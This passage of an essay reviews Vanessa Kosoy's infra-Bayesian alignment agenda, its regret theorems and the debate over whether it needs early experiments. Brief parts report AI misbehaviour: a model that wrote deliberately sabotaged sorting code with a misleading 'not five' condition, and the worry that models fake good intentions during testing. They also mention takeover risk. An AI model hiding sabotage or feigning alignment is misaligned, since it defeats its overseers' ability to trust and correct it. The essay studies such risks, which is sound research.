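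Kosoy believes the agenda could absorb many more people of this kind. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replies that hers has plenty of well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thinks the same list of problems would be useful if AI systems take over alignment research, since few people are thinking about what those systems should work on. Another reader finds the agenda attractive but expects more from approaches that rely on automating research.

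### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Kosoy has stated that the theory has to come first, that theorists are scarce and that some implementations are unsafe to discuss. Any further explanation is inference. The likeliest is that the research programme recruits people for their ability to prove theorems and gives them theorems to prove, so it produces theorems whether or not its leader also wants experiments. The experimental group she described in 2023 would have needed a different kind of recruit. Lack of money may also have mattered. However, the programme she had to call off in 2025 was for training researchers in the agenda, so its cancellation shows that funds were short but not that more money would have led to experiments.

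There may also have been little to run for a long time. In 2023 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed as an open problem how much computation an agent needs to learn in an infra-Bayesian bandit. This is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs, and one of the simplest settings the theory covers. Kosoy had regret bounds for that setting, but a programmer would also have needed to know whether the agent's calculations would finish in a reasonable time.

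## The case for requiring tests early

Many alignment researchers would put experiments before theory, the reverse of Kosoy's order. They expect most useful knowledge about dangerous AI to come from experiments, and they distrust a theory that goes years without one. Most of their arguments are about alignment theory in general. The critics who have studied infra-Bayesianism itself raise narrower objections, some of which experiments could settle.

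### Finding out what is wrong

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, stated the general position in a 2022 comment under her own essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. She thought the vast majority of the technical work that would reduce this risk was empirical, whether measured by hours spent or by credit for the reduction. She was "quite skeptical of most theoretical alignment research" she had seen. Her main exception was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and she disclosed that its founder is her husband.

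Later she separated theory that describes a problem from theory that tries to solve it. She credited early writers such as Nick Bostrom with making people aware of the danger. She was much less excited about later work in the style of MIRI, such as logical induction (a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements) and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about). She did not mention Kosoy, but infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt at a theory of embedded agency, so Cotra's doubts presumably extend to it.

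Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expects alignment to go the same way. He was criticizing ARC's mathematical work, which Cotra exempted. One reply was that an engineer who wants better performance needs only one trick that works and finds out at once whether it does, whereas someone who wants safety has to find every way the system could fail. This weakens the historical argument, because trial and error reveals only the failures that occur during the trials, but it doesn't show that theorists are any better at identifying the rest.

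Early tests can also catch mistakes that proofs miss. A mathematician can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but the proof doesn't show whether those definitions fit any AI system that people will build. Every theorem about agents with credal sets could be correct even if no successful AI system had anything like a credal set. A small program can expose some errors of this kind within weeks, for example by showing that the agent is too slow, too cautious to earn much reward, or no better than a simpler rival.

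Finding false assumptions early matters most when results build on one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group adds one layer to its theory each year for ten years, and each new layer has a 10% chance of depending on an assumption that is false of real AI systems. A false assumption spoils its own layer and all later ones. If the group tests nothing until the end, it should expect to lose about 4.1 of its ten years' work. If it tests each layer on completion and replaces the bad ones before going on, it should expect to lose one year. This assumes that a quick test would catch the false assumption, which is doubtful when the assumption matters only for very powerful systems.

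*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that fields without evidence split into rival schools that nobody can decide between. Its examples include political science, military strategy and, more tentatively, high-energy particle physics, where new experimental results are extremely hard to get. According to the essay, physicists' mathematical talent has not protected them from this. The warning is about alignment in general, but it applies with some force to a programme that recruits people for their ability to prove theorems.

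Empirical research has problems too. One commenter told Cotra that the previous five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside attempts to understand what happens inside neural networks. Cotra conceded that there was much less good empirical work than there could be, but argued that early steps look dull because much of their value is in the skills and tools people gain, which a paper doesn't convey.

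Experimenters can also measure the wrong thing. Another forum writer imagines a strict empiricist with two incompatible figures for the reabsorption of a neurotransmitter. She repeats both experiments and gets the same two figures, but she never considers that one experiment might be measuring something else, because that would require conceptual thinking. This example supports having theorists work alongside experimenters, but it doesn't support delaying the experiments.

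### Criticism of the agenda itself

Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AI safety* (2021), calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first". She looks for precise criteria that would guarantee an algorithm is safe, then for algorithms that provably meet them. In the more popular "algorithms-first" approach, researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to advanced AI and work out how to make it safe. This difference explains part of the dispute over tests, because algorithms-first researchers have something to run from the start, while desiderata-first researchers may have nothing to run for years. If they have chosen the wrong criteria, they may not find out in that time.

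In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claimed that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, there must be some natural prior under which its average regret vanishes in the limit. In her view, an algorithm without this property would not deserve to be called reasonable. She added that deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such bounds, although nobody knows how to describe them yet.

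If she is right, regret bounds already apply to systems that engineers use. But as it stands, no experiment could contradict the claim, because it does not specify the prior and excludes as unreasonable any algorithm that fails. It would become testable if someone proposed a particular prior. Experimenters could then draw tasks from that prior, train a network on them and see whether its loss per step shrinks as predicted.

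Infra-Bayesianism also depends on there being workable credal sets that are both true of the world and narrow enough to be useful. In an online exchange about the theory, one participant called this a real assumption, since not every possible world has useful partial descriptions. Another objected that none of the technical results seemed to involve usefulness. Both points seem correct. The theorems hold for whatever sets the designer supplies, so they cannot show that good sets exist. Anyone building an agent for a practical problem would have to write the sets down, and success or failure at that would be evidence about whether good ones exist.

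David Matolcsi, who studied the theory as a MATS scholar, wrote in 2023 that the sets would probably have to be infeasibly detailed for an infra-Bayesian agent to work well, which is much the same fault that Kosoy finds with Bayesian hypotheses. One reader asked whether an agent that always considers the worst case would do worse than a Bayesian in ordinary, non-adversarial conditions. If so, training would be unlikely to produce infra-Bayesian agents. Matolcsi agreed that the theory was unnecessarily paranoid. He guessed that only the basic Bayesian insight, that agents revise their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, would help anyone understand how an AI thinks. He reported that Kosoy guessed real systems will approximate infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for the theory to be informative. Neither of them had data to support these conflicting forecasts about trained systems.

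Matolcsi also reviewed the theorems in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) and concluded that the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might plausibly bring researchers closer to good ones. One of his examples shows what a proof can leave open about the classical learners that infra-Bayesianism is meant to improve on.

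In a simplified version, an agent chooses repeatedly between a good action and a bad one, and its observations don't affect which is which. All its hypotheses are bandits, meaning here that each observation depends only on chance and the latest action. The agent takes the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and once the pattern breaks, it takes the good action forever. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the bad action only twice on average. Under every other bandit, the expected number of bad actions is also small and does not grow with time, so by the standard definition the agent has learned the whole class. But if the observations alternate forever, it takes the bad action every time.

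With this example, Matolcsi showed without an experiment that low regret within a class of hypotheses does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it. He admitted that the policy felt contrived and wondered why any agent would have such a defect, but he left that question aside because his subject was provable guarantees. An experimenter could test whether the defect is common by training a few hundred learners on bandits, showing them alternating sequences and counting how many fail.

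Few people have proposed work of this sort for infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, lists dozens of titles up to December 2025. Only one title mentions a test, and it belongs to an August 2022 project proposal on the physicalist definition of an agent.

### Which parts would matter in practice

The 2025 discussion in which Kosoy declined to talk about heuristic implementations began with a proposal by Abram Demski in *abramdemski's Shortform*, a page of brief posts he started in 2020. Demski listed ways to give AI companies a safer technology to switch to. One was to scale up infra-Bayesianism, which he described as an existing theory that would need a "totally groundbreaking implementation". He called for success to be shown empirically, by taking the existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in AI systems and building something that is safer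 on several of the same metrics without gaming them.

The commenter Cole Wyeth expected few of the theorems to carry over to language models, and he wanted people to keep this in mind when deciding which parts of the theory to develop. He couldn't see how infra-Bayesianism would apply to pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. He also doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to building a safe language-model agent. He thought the part most likely to carry over was some form of pessimism under uncertainty. The researcher Michael Cohen had already used pessimism in his work and, as far as Wyeth knew, had mentioned infra-Bayesianism about once, as a source of intuition.

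Wyeth said that none of this was really a criticism of infra-Bayesianism, and he agreed with Kosoy that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agents. His point is still awkward for the agenda. If pessimism is all that carries over, engineers can build it in without the theorems, and more theorems of the same kind will not make their systems safer. A modest experiment could test this by comparing an infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary one that has a crude penalty for uncertainty.

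Demski replied that Wyeth lacked imagination. He speculated that designers could stay close to current neural networks without using reward to train whole chains of reasoning. His alternative resembled model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Such a system would at least have an explicit model, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses could replace or extend. Finding out whether it would perform well enough for a company to adopt would require testing it.

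### Aaronson's criterion

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known mainly for quantum computing, asks for less than Cotra does. "You need a clear mathematical theory, or you need experiments or data," he said in an interview with Filan (2023). He thinks either is enough because each provides "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk a few weeks later, Aaronson (2023) wrote slightly more mildly that scientists "generally want" at least one of the two.

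He told Filan that quantum computing did well for decades on theory alone, and that the first experiments on a scale that interested theorists were only three years old. Deep learning had progressed with enormous amounts of data and almost no theory to explain it. Alignment had long lacked both data and theory, which he thought made progress almost impossible. He compared it to string theory, which lacks both directly relevant experiments and a clear mathematical definition.

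Infra-Bayesianism, which Aaronson did not discuss, appears to meet his criterion, since it has exact definitions and other mathematicians can find errors in its proofs. But the theory of quantum computers rests on tested physics. Aaronson traces it back to the equation that Erwin Schrödinger wrote down in 1926, and physicists have tested quantum mechanics thoroughly since then. A theorist who derives a limit on quantum computers from that equation mainly has to get the derivation right. Kosoy has no such tested equation for agents. She can use mathematics to discover that a proof fails or that a definition has absurd consequences, as traps show for some kinds of regret bound, but not to discover that real AI systems are unlike the agents she has defined.

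Filan pointed out that parts of string theory are rigorous enough to fill a mathematics textbook. Aaronson agreed that string theorists had achieved an amazing amount by breaking off small pieces they could study mathematically, and recommended the same strategy for any field without a full theory or good data. An infra-Bayesian bandit is a small piece of this kind, and a workable program for one could add data to the existing theorems.

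One reader objected to Aaronson's choice of experimental work. The reader argued that nobody can experiment more than once with superhuman general agents, so researchers need a rigorous theory that describes the possible agents and identifies the aligned ones. The reader knew of only one programme attempting this, infra-Bayesianism, and did not expect it to succeed in time, but thought a hundred such programmes with thousands of people might. The reader retracted the post after Aaronson replied by email.

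Nate Soares makes a related argument, without the retraction, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He thinks people will have to rely, for at least some parts of a system's design, on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. This is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't justify leaving the theory untested, because its users would want as many low-stakes checks as possible before an attempt they cannot repeat.

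Those checks are worth more if dangerous abilities appear gradually, because a long period of clumsy deceit would let researchers study the problem before it becomes dangerous. Aaronson expected gradual change. In 2023 he cited a language model that had been asked for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model wrote one with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. He said that if the change were sudden, he would tend to agree with the pessimists that people are doomed.

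By October 2025 Aaronson sounded more worried about the limits of experiment. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of a talk to a British government workshop, he described recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical" and said he feared such ideas "will stop working when it counts". Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have professed good intentions in testing. The company still needs to know whether the model will act on them after deployment or was telling the testers what they wanted to hear. Aaronson would like theorems about how models behave on inputs unlike any in their training, to begin telling these cases apart.

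He did not claim to know how to get them. After a few years in the field, he had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute, only a collection of separate problems. Many of these concern neural networks like those engineers already build, such as what someone can learn from a network's weights in a reasonable time. His practice is therefore a compromise between Kosoy's and Cotra's, in that he proves theorems, but often about networks that other people can train and inspect.

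### Other sources of knowledge

Another intermediate view is that alignment has to draw on more ways of gaining knowledge than the standard scientific ones. One essayist compares the field to the search for a cure for a disease that has not appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or try a drug on a patient. Researchers can study existing AI systems, just as they could study similar diseases, but they have to argue separately that the results will carry over. The essayist recommends borrowing from philosophy, from "pre-mortems" (in which planners imagine that a project has failed and work out why) and above all from theoretical computer science. The essayist also recommends that researchers state which method they are using, so that critics can attack its weak points instead of dismissing it as strange.

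One of the essayist's examples is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. Theorists proved that its running time grows exponentially with problem size on some inputs, yet it runs fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy with smoothed analysis. They added a little random noise to each input, averaged the running time over the noise, and then looked for the input with the worst average. The hard inputs are so rare and isolated that a slight disturbance usually turns them into easy ones. The essayist sees the same pattern in an argument about AI: some goals would not lead a capable agent to seek power, but they are similarly rare, and a small change to one usually produces a goal that would.

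The essayist defends unusual kinds of theoretical argument, but the history of the simplex algorithm also supports early tests. The worst-case theorem was true but gave a poor idea of how the algorithm performs, as people knew from running it. Theorists then developed better theory to explain what those people had seen. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for a worst case. People could run them in less hostile environments to learn how they perform there, and the results might help theorists decide which bounds are worth proving.

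### The facts in dispute

Kosoy and her critics disagree partly about research taste, but much of their dispute is over a factual question, which is how well a theorem applies to an AI system that only roughly meets its assumptions. If the conclusions still hold for such a system, a proof can partly substitute for an experiment. But if small departures from the assumptions invalidate the conclusions, the theorems will be of little use for understanding real systems until somebody measures those departures.

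The demand for early tests is reasonable only if some infra-Bayesian algorithm can finish running on a nontrivial problem in an acceptable time. If none can, critics should object to how much computation these algorithms need, and the agenda would need theorems about that before it needed experiments.

Trained networks might supply evidence even if the theory's own algorithms are too slow. Kosoy expects capable systems to approximate the agents she describes, while Matolcsi doubts it. Measurements of trained networks could help decide between these views if someone can say precisely what would count as a sign of a credal set or a worst-case choice in a network.

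The remaining disagreement is about how much time people have. On *abramdemski's Shortform*, Wyeth considered a scenario that would require a working alternative within about two years, while Kosoy thought people more likely than not have over fifteen years.

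## Whether theorems can stand in for experiments

Kosoy thinks a theory can earn credibility before anyone tests it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes starting from plausible assumptions and trying to build a theory from them. She counts richness, connections with other bodies of knowledge, explanatory power and practical usefulness each as evidence that the theory is on the right track. She adds that people would probably learn something from a failed attempt too.

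### Richness as evidence

Kosoy describes this method while defending expected utility, the principle that a rational agent chooses the option with the best average outcome by its own values. Several theorems derive the principle from a few natural assumptions about consistent choice, and critics often attack one of the assumptions. She thinks these critics miss the point, because such a theorem is only a piece of evidence and nobody should expect a conclusive proof. She gives more weight to the work built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning.

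Infra-Bayesianism does fairly well on richness and connections. Its update rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had described in different mathematical language. It can represent problems in which a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, and Kosoy does not see how the alternative approaches to nonrealizability could do this or produce infra-Bayesian physicalism. She also says that two other departures from expected utility are special cases of it. In quantilization, the agent picks at random from the top fraction of its options, and Nash bargaining maximises the product of several expected utilities.

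Explanatory power and practical usefulness are harder to show without data. A theory of agents needs observed behaviour to explain, and people can only find out whether it is useful by applying it. Expected utility has passed this kind of test, since engineers have used control theory in working machines for decades, so it is a poor example of a theory supported by richness alone.

Richard Dawid, a philosopher of physics, made a similar case for string theory in a 2013 book. Kosoy does not mention him when she describes her method, so the comparison is an interpretation. Dawid argued that confidence in an untested theory can reasonably rise if physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none, if earlier theories in the same research tradition passed when they were eventually tested, and if the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. The main objection is that scientists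 are poor judges of how many alternatives they have failed to imagine. Critics such as the physicist Carlo Rovelli accept such considerations as reasons to work on a theory, but not as confirmation of it.

Kosoy's appeal to richness is closest to Dawid's point about unexpected explanations. Dawid's argument from a lack of alternatives would help her less, because few people have looked for any and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists other approaches to nonrealizability. The record of the research tradition is mixed. Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, says that PAC learning, the field's standard framework, gave useful predictions about practical methods until neural networks took over.

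### The 2024 bandit theorem

The agenda's main evidence is mathematical. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends the theory of bandits to credal sets. Each option, called an arm, has a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary who knows the choice and the whole history picks any distribution from that arm's set. The adversary mainly represents features of the world that are hard to model. Kosoy measures the agent's regret over N rounds against the highest lower expectation of any arm, assuming the worst adversary.

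One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another runs to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total of beach and cinema trips is constant but unknown, and so is the expected traffic on the third road. How people divide their trips between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, and may change abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold. The usual stochastic theory does not apply because it requires a fixed distribution for each arm. The adversarial theory does not apply either, because it requires the reward to vary with the arm in a regular way.

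Kosoy's algorithm for such problems keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that do not fit and repeats the process with the rest. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but acts as if the most favorable remaining hypothesis is true.

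She proves that the algorithm's regret, apart from logarithmic factors, grows no faster than

R · (1/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C.

- D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown quantities.
- D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome.
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.
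- R measures how unevenly those conditions respond to different changes in the outcome.
- S is the sine of the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of possible outcomes, taken for the worst arm and hypothesis.

When S is small, the credal set only grazes the boundary, and a slight error in the learned conditions can move it a long way. Suppose the possible outcomes form a ball of radius 1. If a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a plane 0.6 from the centre, the sine is at least 0.8, so 1/S is at most 1.25. If the plane is 0.995 from the centre, the sine may be as low as 0.1, which makes the bound eight times as large.

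Kosoy also proves lower bounds on regret that hold for any algorithm. They show that any upper bound in these terms must include D_Z, S and R, though she does not know whether D_W is necessary. In the example showing that S is needed, the arms form a sphere in D dimensions. When S is about 1/N, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √N for D = 5 and N^0.8 for D = 11.

This example also shows why the theorem excludes many natural hypotheses. As S shrinks to zero, the hypotheses in the example turn into inequalities, and no power of N below 1 bounds the regret in every dimension. Kosoy ran into this obstacle in her early attempts to prove a bound, so she assumed that every hypothesis consists of equations. The earlier claim that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7 is an inequality, so her theorem doesn't cover it. If the only outcomes are heads and tails, her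 assumptions allow a hypothesis to give an exact chance of heads or to leave it completely open, but nothing in between. Readers would be unlikely to guess this restriction from an informal description of the theory. Existing adversarial algorithms can handle hypotheses with inequalities if there are only a few arms.

The upper bound is also loose for the ordinary linear bandit, a well-understood problem in which the expected reward is a linear function of D features of the arm. Kosoy's theorem gives regret of order D²√N over N rounds, but Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already proved that D√N is possible and that no algorithm can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a D²√N bound guarantees an average loss per round of 0.1 after D⁴/0.01 rounds, while a D√N bound guarantees it after D²/0.01. With ten features, that is a million rounds against ten thousand. Kosoy's algorithm may learn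 much faster than its proof guarantees, and someone could find out by running it.

### The 2025 results

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) dropped the linear structure. Its models assign each action a credal set of distributions over observations. An action can be a whole plan for an episode, so the framework covers some reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

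They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a tool from ordinary learning theory. A good agent should choose actions that either earn close to the best possible reward or help it work out which model is true. The coefficient measures how much regret the agent must risk from models that its actions cannot tell apart from its current belief. When the models are sets, whether the agent can tell two of them apart may depend on which one produces the data. A broad set could have produced anything that a narrower set inside it produces, so data from the narrow set cannot rule out the broad one, but data from the broad set may rule out the narrow one.

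"Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making" proves upper and lower bounds that do not match but are enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow as a power of time below 1. For linear problems like those in the 2024 thesis, it replaces the square of the dimension in the regret bound with the dimension. It does not address whether the agent's calculations are feasible.

Appel and Kosoy also improved an earlier bound for worlds with few states. For T episodes of H steps, with n states and A actions, their regret bound is of order H√(n³AT). With 10 states and 4 actions, n³A is 4,000. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, total regret can't exceed HT for any agent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after 4,000 episodes, and below a tenth of it only after 400,000. A real agent might learn such a small world much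 faster, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

The definition of regret also uses a weaker comparison than the usual one in adversarial reinforcement learning, which measures the agent against the best action in hindsight. This choice is reasonable because an earlier theorem describes a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

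Kosoy's other 2025 paper, on ambiguous online learning, concerns prediction without actions. The learner may name several possible labels for the next item. Its answer is correct if it includes the true label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. She proves that for any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, of order √N or of order N, up to logarithmic factors. This result again assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, although that hypothesis may allow several labels for the same item.

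### When no hypothesis holds

All these guarantees require at least one of the incomplete hypotheses to be true. Appel and Kosoy call an environment consistent with a model if, after any history and for any action, the environment's distribution over observations belongs to the model's set. When several models are consistent with the environment, an agent with low regret earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. If no model is consistent with the environment, the theorem guarantees nothing. The 2024 theorem has the same limit, and its algorithm could discard every hypothesis. Kosoy doesn't say what the algorithm should do in that case.

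In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi, the MATS scholar who judged the general guarantees "pretty weak", calls a class of hypotheses learnable if there are policies whose average regret approaches zero under every hypothesis as the agent's lifetime grows. Classical theorists have proved learnability for bandits and for worlds with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy has proved infra-Bayesian counterparts of both results, the second of which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does.

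Matolcsi then argued that these theorems do not rule out the defect described in the previous section, in which an agent takes a bad action as long as its observations alternate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent loses 3 from each bad observation and another 1 each time it takes the bad action. Under a hypothesis that leaves the observations open, the adversary can show a bad observation every round, so the agent loses 3 per round. If the adversary alternated good and bad observations to trigger the defect, the agent would lose an average of only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per round. The worst case therefore never involves the defect, and the agent can have it without any extra regret. If a hypothesis instead keeps the probability of a bad observation below 1, a long alternation is too unlikely to matter.

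A richer class of hypotheses can do better, as Matolcsi showed using square-free numbers. These are numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1, and they make up about 60.8% of whole numbers. Suppose bad observations at exactly the square-free positions trigger a defect in an agent. The agent then loses 3 × 0.608 + 1 = 2.82 per round, which is still less than 3, so an agent with low regret can still have the defect. Now add the hypothesis that every observation at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is good, while the others can be good or bad. Under this hypothesis, an adversary can make at most two thirds of the observations bad, so a sensible agent loses at most 2 per round. But the adversary can still produce the square-free sequence, which makes an agent with the defect lose 2.82. That agent has a regret of 0.82 per round, so no agent with low regret can have the defect.

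This improves on the classical guarantee. The new hypothesis protects the agent even though it describes the sequence only roughly, whereas a classical learner with finite-state hypotheses can keep the defect. But the protection depends on having a partial hypothesis that fits closely enough, and Matolcsi did not know how detailed such hypotheses would generally need to be.

He also pointed out that a Bayesian can sometimes succeed even when none of its hypotheses is true. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane considered sequences whose even-numbered bits are all the same and whose odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They proved that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior converges on the truth for the even bits. This is essentially the example that Kosoy uses to motivate credal sets. The result shows that a false prior need not lead to bad predictions, but it does not remove the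 need for another approach, because the predictor is uncomputable and nobody knew whether the result still holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias.

### The hot stove

One of Matolcsi's objections concerns an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has no model of. If enough good things then happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, its guarantee no longer holds, and it might touch the stove again.

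One possible repair is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from unexplained events. Matolcsi rejected this because such a limit needs a time frame. If the limit applies to every stretch of some fixed length, an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad events will eventually violate it. If it applies to the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on how long the agent lives. For example, the hypothesis might be that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by getting burned for half its life.

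Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do, and that early experimenters with chemicals may have looked foolish too. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored and been burned many times. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but she thought a natural algorithm would do so only if it were worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

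She then looked for a stronger requirement that would rule it out, and proposed that the agent should converge on a policy that remains optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. She withdrew this in a later comment, because a broad hypothesis and a narrower one inside it can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, so it may have to keep exploring. Matolcsi needed only the definitions to find the gap in the guarantee, and Kosoy needed only the definitions to propose a fix and then refute it, so neither had to run a program.

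She replied that it was natural to assume a rich and workable set of hypotheses exists, since a version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on computation would almost work. She also relied on experience, namely the success of simple deep learning algorithms in many different domains.

### When a learner has to simulate its world

The case for credal sets also depends on how much an agent loses by having only hypotheses it can simulate. Pathak, the reader of Gelb's introduction who proposed the example of the hidden function that measures either cliques or independent sets, used it to ask when learning requires exact simulation. He suspects that, under most reasonable definitions, the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute. Learning theorists already have one such measure of complexity, the VC dimension, which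 reflects how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce.

Part of the answer is Kosoy's point that an agent must also find a good policy for the hypothesis it identifies. The inability of the learner in Pathak's example to compute cliques does no harm if it is rewarded for naming the function, but if it is rewarded for predicting the function's value on new and difficult graphs, it can know the right hypothesis and still fail. Many tasks probably lie between these cases, since a rough prediction is often good enough to act on. A proof about learners cannot show how often real tasks require more than that, because the answer depends on the tasks.

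### What proofs leave open

A proof can show that a guarantee is weak or that a requirement is inconsistent, but not that an assumption about the world is false. Pathak raised this worry about another framework for provable guarantees, which starts from a model of the world. If the world departs from the model, he wrote, "then we have a problem". He allowed that the model might be only a short list of assumptions, such as that the data seen in deployment come from the same source as the training data. Credal sets let a designer make similarly modest assumptions, but in Kosoy's traffic example the city would still have to count trips to find out whether their expected total is constant.

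A theorist also has to choose a standard by which to judge the agent. Pathak had expected credal sets to enter the theory through regret, not reward. In his version, the agent has a credal set C of distributions P over environments e, and it chooses the policy π that minimises

max over P in C of the expected value, under P, of regret(π, e).

This is ordinary worst-case regret if C contains every distribution, and Bayesian regret if C contains only one. Minimizing this regret can lead to a different choice than maximin. In the earlier betting example, where the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet on heads can fall short of the best option by up to 0.20, the safe payment of 0.45 by up to 0.25, and a bet on tails by up to 0.40. Pathak's agent would therefore bet on heads, while the maximin agent would take the safe payment. Theorists can study either rule, but which one earns more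 depends on the coins the agent encounters.

Bounds can also mislead someone choosing an algorithm. Kosoy discusses work by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband on repeated games in which a player does not know the payoffs. The regret bound for their algorithm, Game UCB, grows with the number of moves open to both players, while the bound for Exp3, a standard older algorithm, does not depend on the opponent's number of moves. If each player has ten moves, the bound for Game UCB is about three times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yet O'Donoghue and his colleagues reported that Game UCB did better than Exp3 in many of their experiments, and they had no solid theorem to explain why.

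Kosoy's thesis partly explains this. She proves that regret can grow with the logarithm of N instead of its square root if the possible games differ clearly enough, but her proof is for her own algorithm and not for Game UCB. Here the experiments came first and gave the theorist something to explain. Choosing between the two algorithms by their bounds alone would often have meant picking the worse one.

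## Infra-Bayesian agents run on small decision problems

O'Donoghue and his colleagues could compare Game UCB with Exp3 because both algorithms finish quickly on a small game. An infra-Bayesian agent written directly from the definitions would never finish, because its beliefs are infinite objects. Even a finite version can face planning problems that no known method solves quickly in general. Aryal and colleagues got an agent running in May 2026 by choosing problems small enough to avoid both difficulties. Their experiments show that programmers can build the theory's central objects, but are only weak evidence that the agent does better than simpler ones.

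### Obstacles to running the theory

In the full theory, a probability distribution is defined over complete histories, which are infinite sequences of actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 4^20 (about a trillion) histories of 20 steps, and a distribution has to give each a probability. A credal set usually contains infinitely many such distributions, and an infradistribution attaches a scale and a constant to each one.

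Planning is hard too. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard once environments may contain traps. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, many of them in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one. This holds even if the agent has only a few hypotheses and none of them involves chance. Without traps, an agent can experiment until it knows which hypothesis is true and then follow the best plan for that one, but traps may force it to follow a plan that works tolerably under all of them from the first step. A sequence of 100 choices between two actions already allows 2^100 plans.

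This result is about Bayesian agents, so it gives no reason to prefer them to infra-Bayesian ones. A Bayesian belief is an infradistribution with a single member, so a method that planned quickly for every infradistribution would also plan quickly for every Bayesian belief.

Kosoy's 2024 bandit algorithm doesn't have to deal with traps, but it may still be slow. It finds the most favourable remaining hypothesis by searching over pairs of hypotheses and arms, and for each pair it has to find the worst outcome the hypothesis allows. After each round it also has to find the remaining hypothesis that fits the average outcome least well. The set of remaining hypotheses may not be convex, and finding a maximum over a non-convex set is often difficult. Kosoy wrote that her analysis "ignored computational complexity", and she left open when this algorithm, or any other with low regret, can run efficiently.

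*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) makes that question precise, in a setting that is essentially Kosoy's. A learner is statistically efficient if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whichever hypothesis is true. To be computationally efficient, it must also run in time polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret must stay below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α > 0.

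A learner can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a problem has 50 unknown yes-or-no facts, which makes 2^50 hypotheses, or about 10^15. A learner that lists them all might find the true one in very few rounds, but its first calculation could take longer than anyone would wait. With five unknown facts there are only 32 hypotheses, and the same method finishes at once. A programmer who wants to see an infra-Bayesian agent work can therefore start with tiny problems and leave the general problem of efficient computation to theorists.

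### How the agent stores its beliefs

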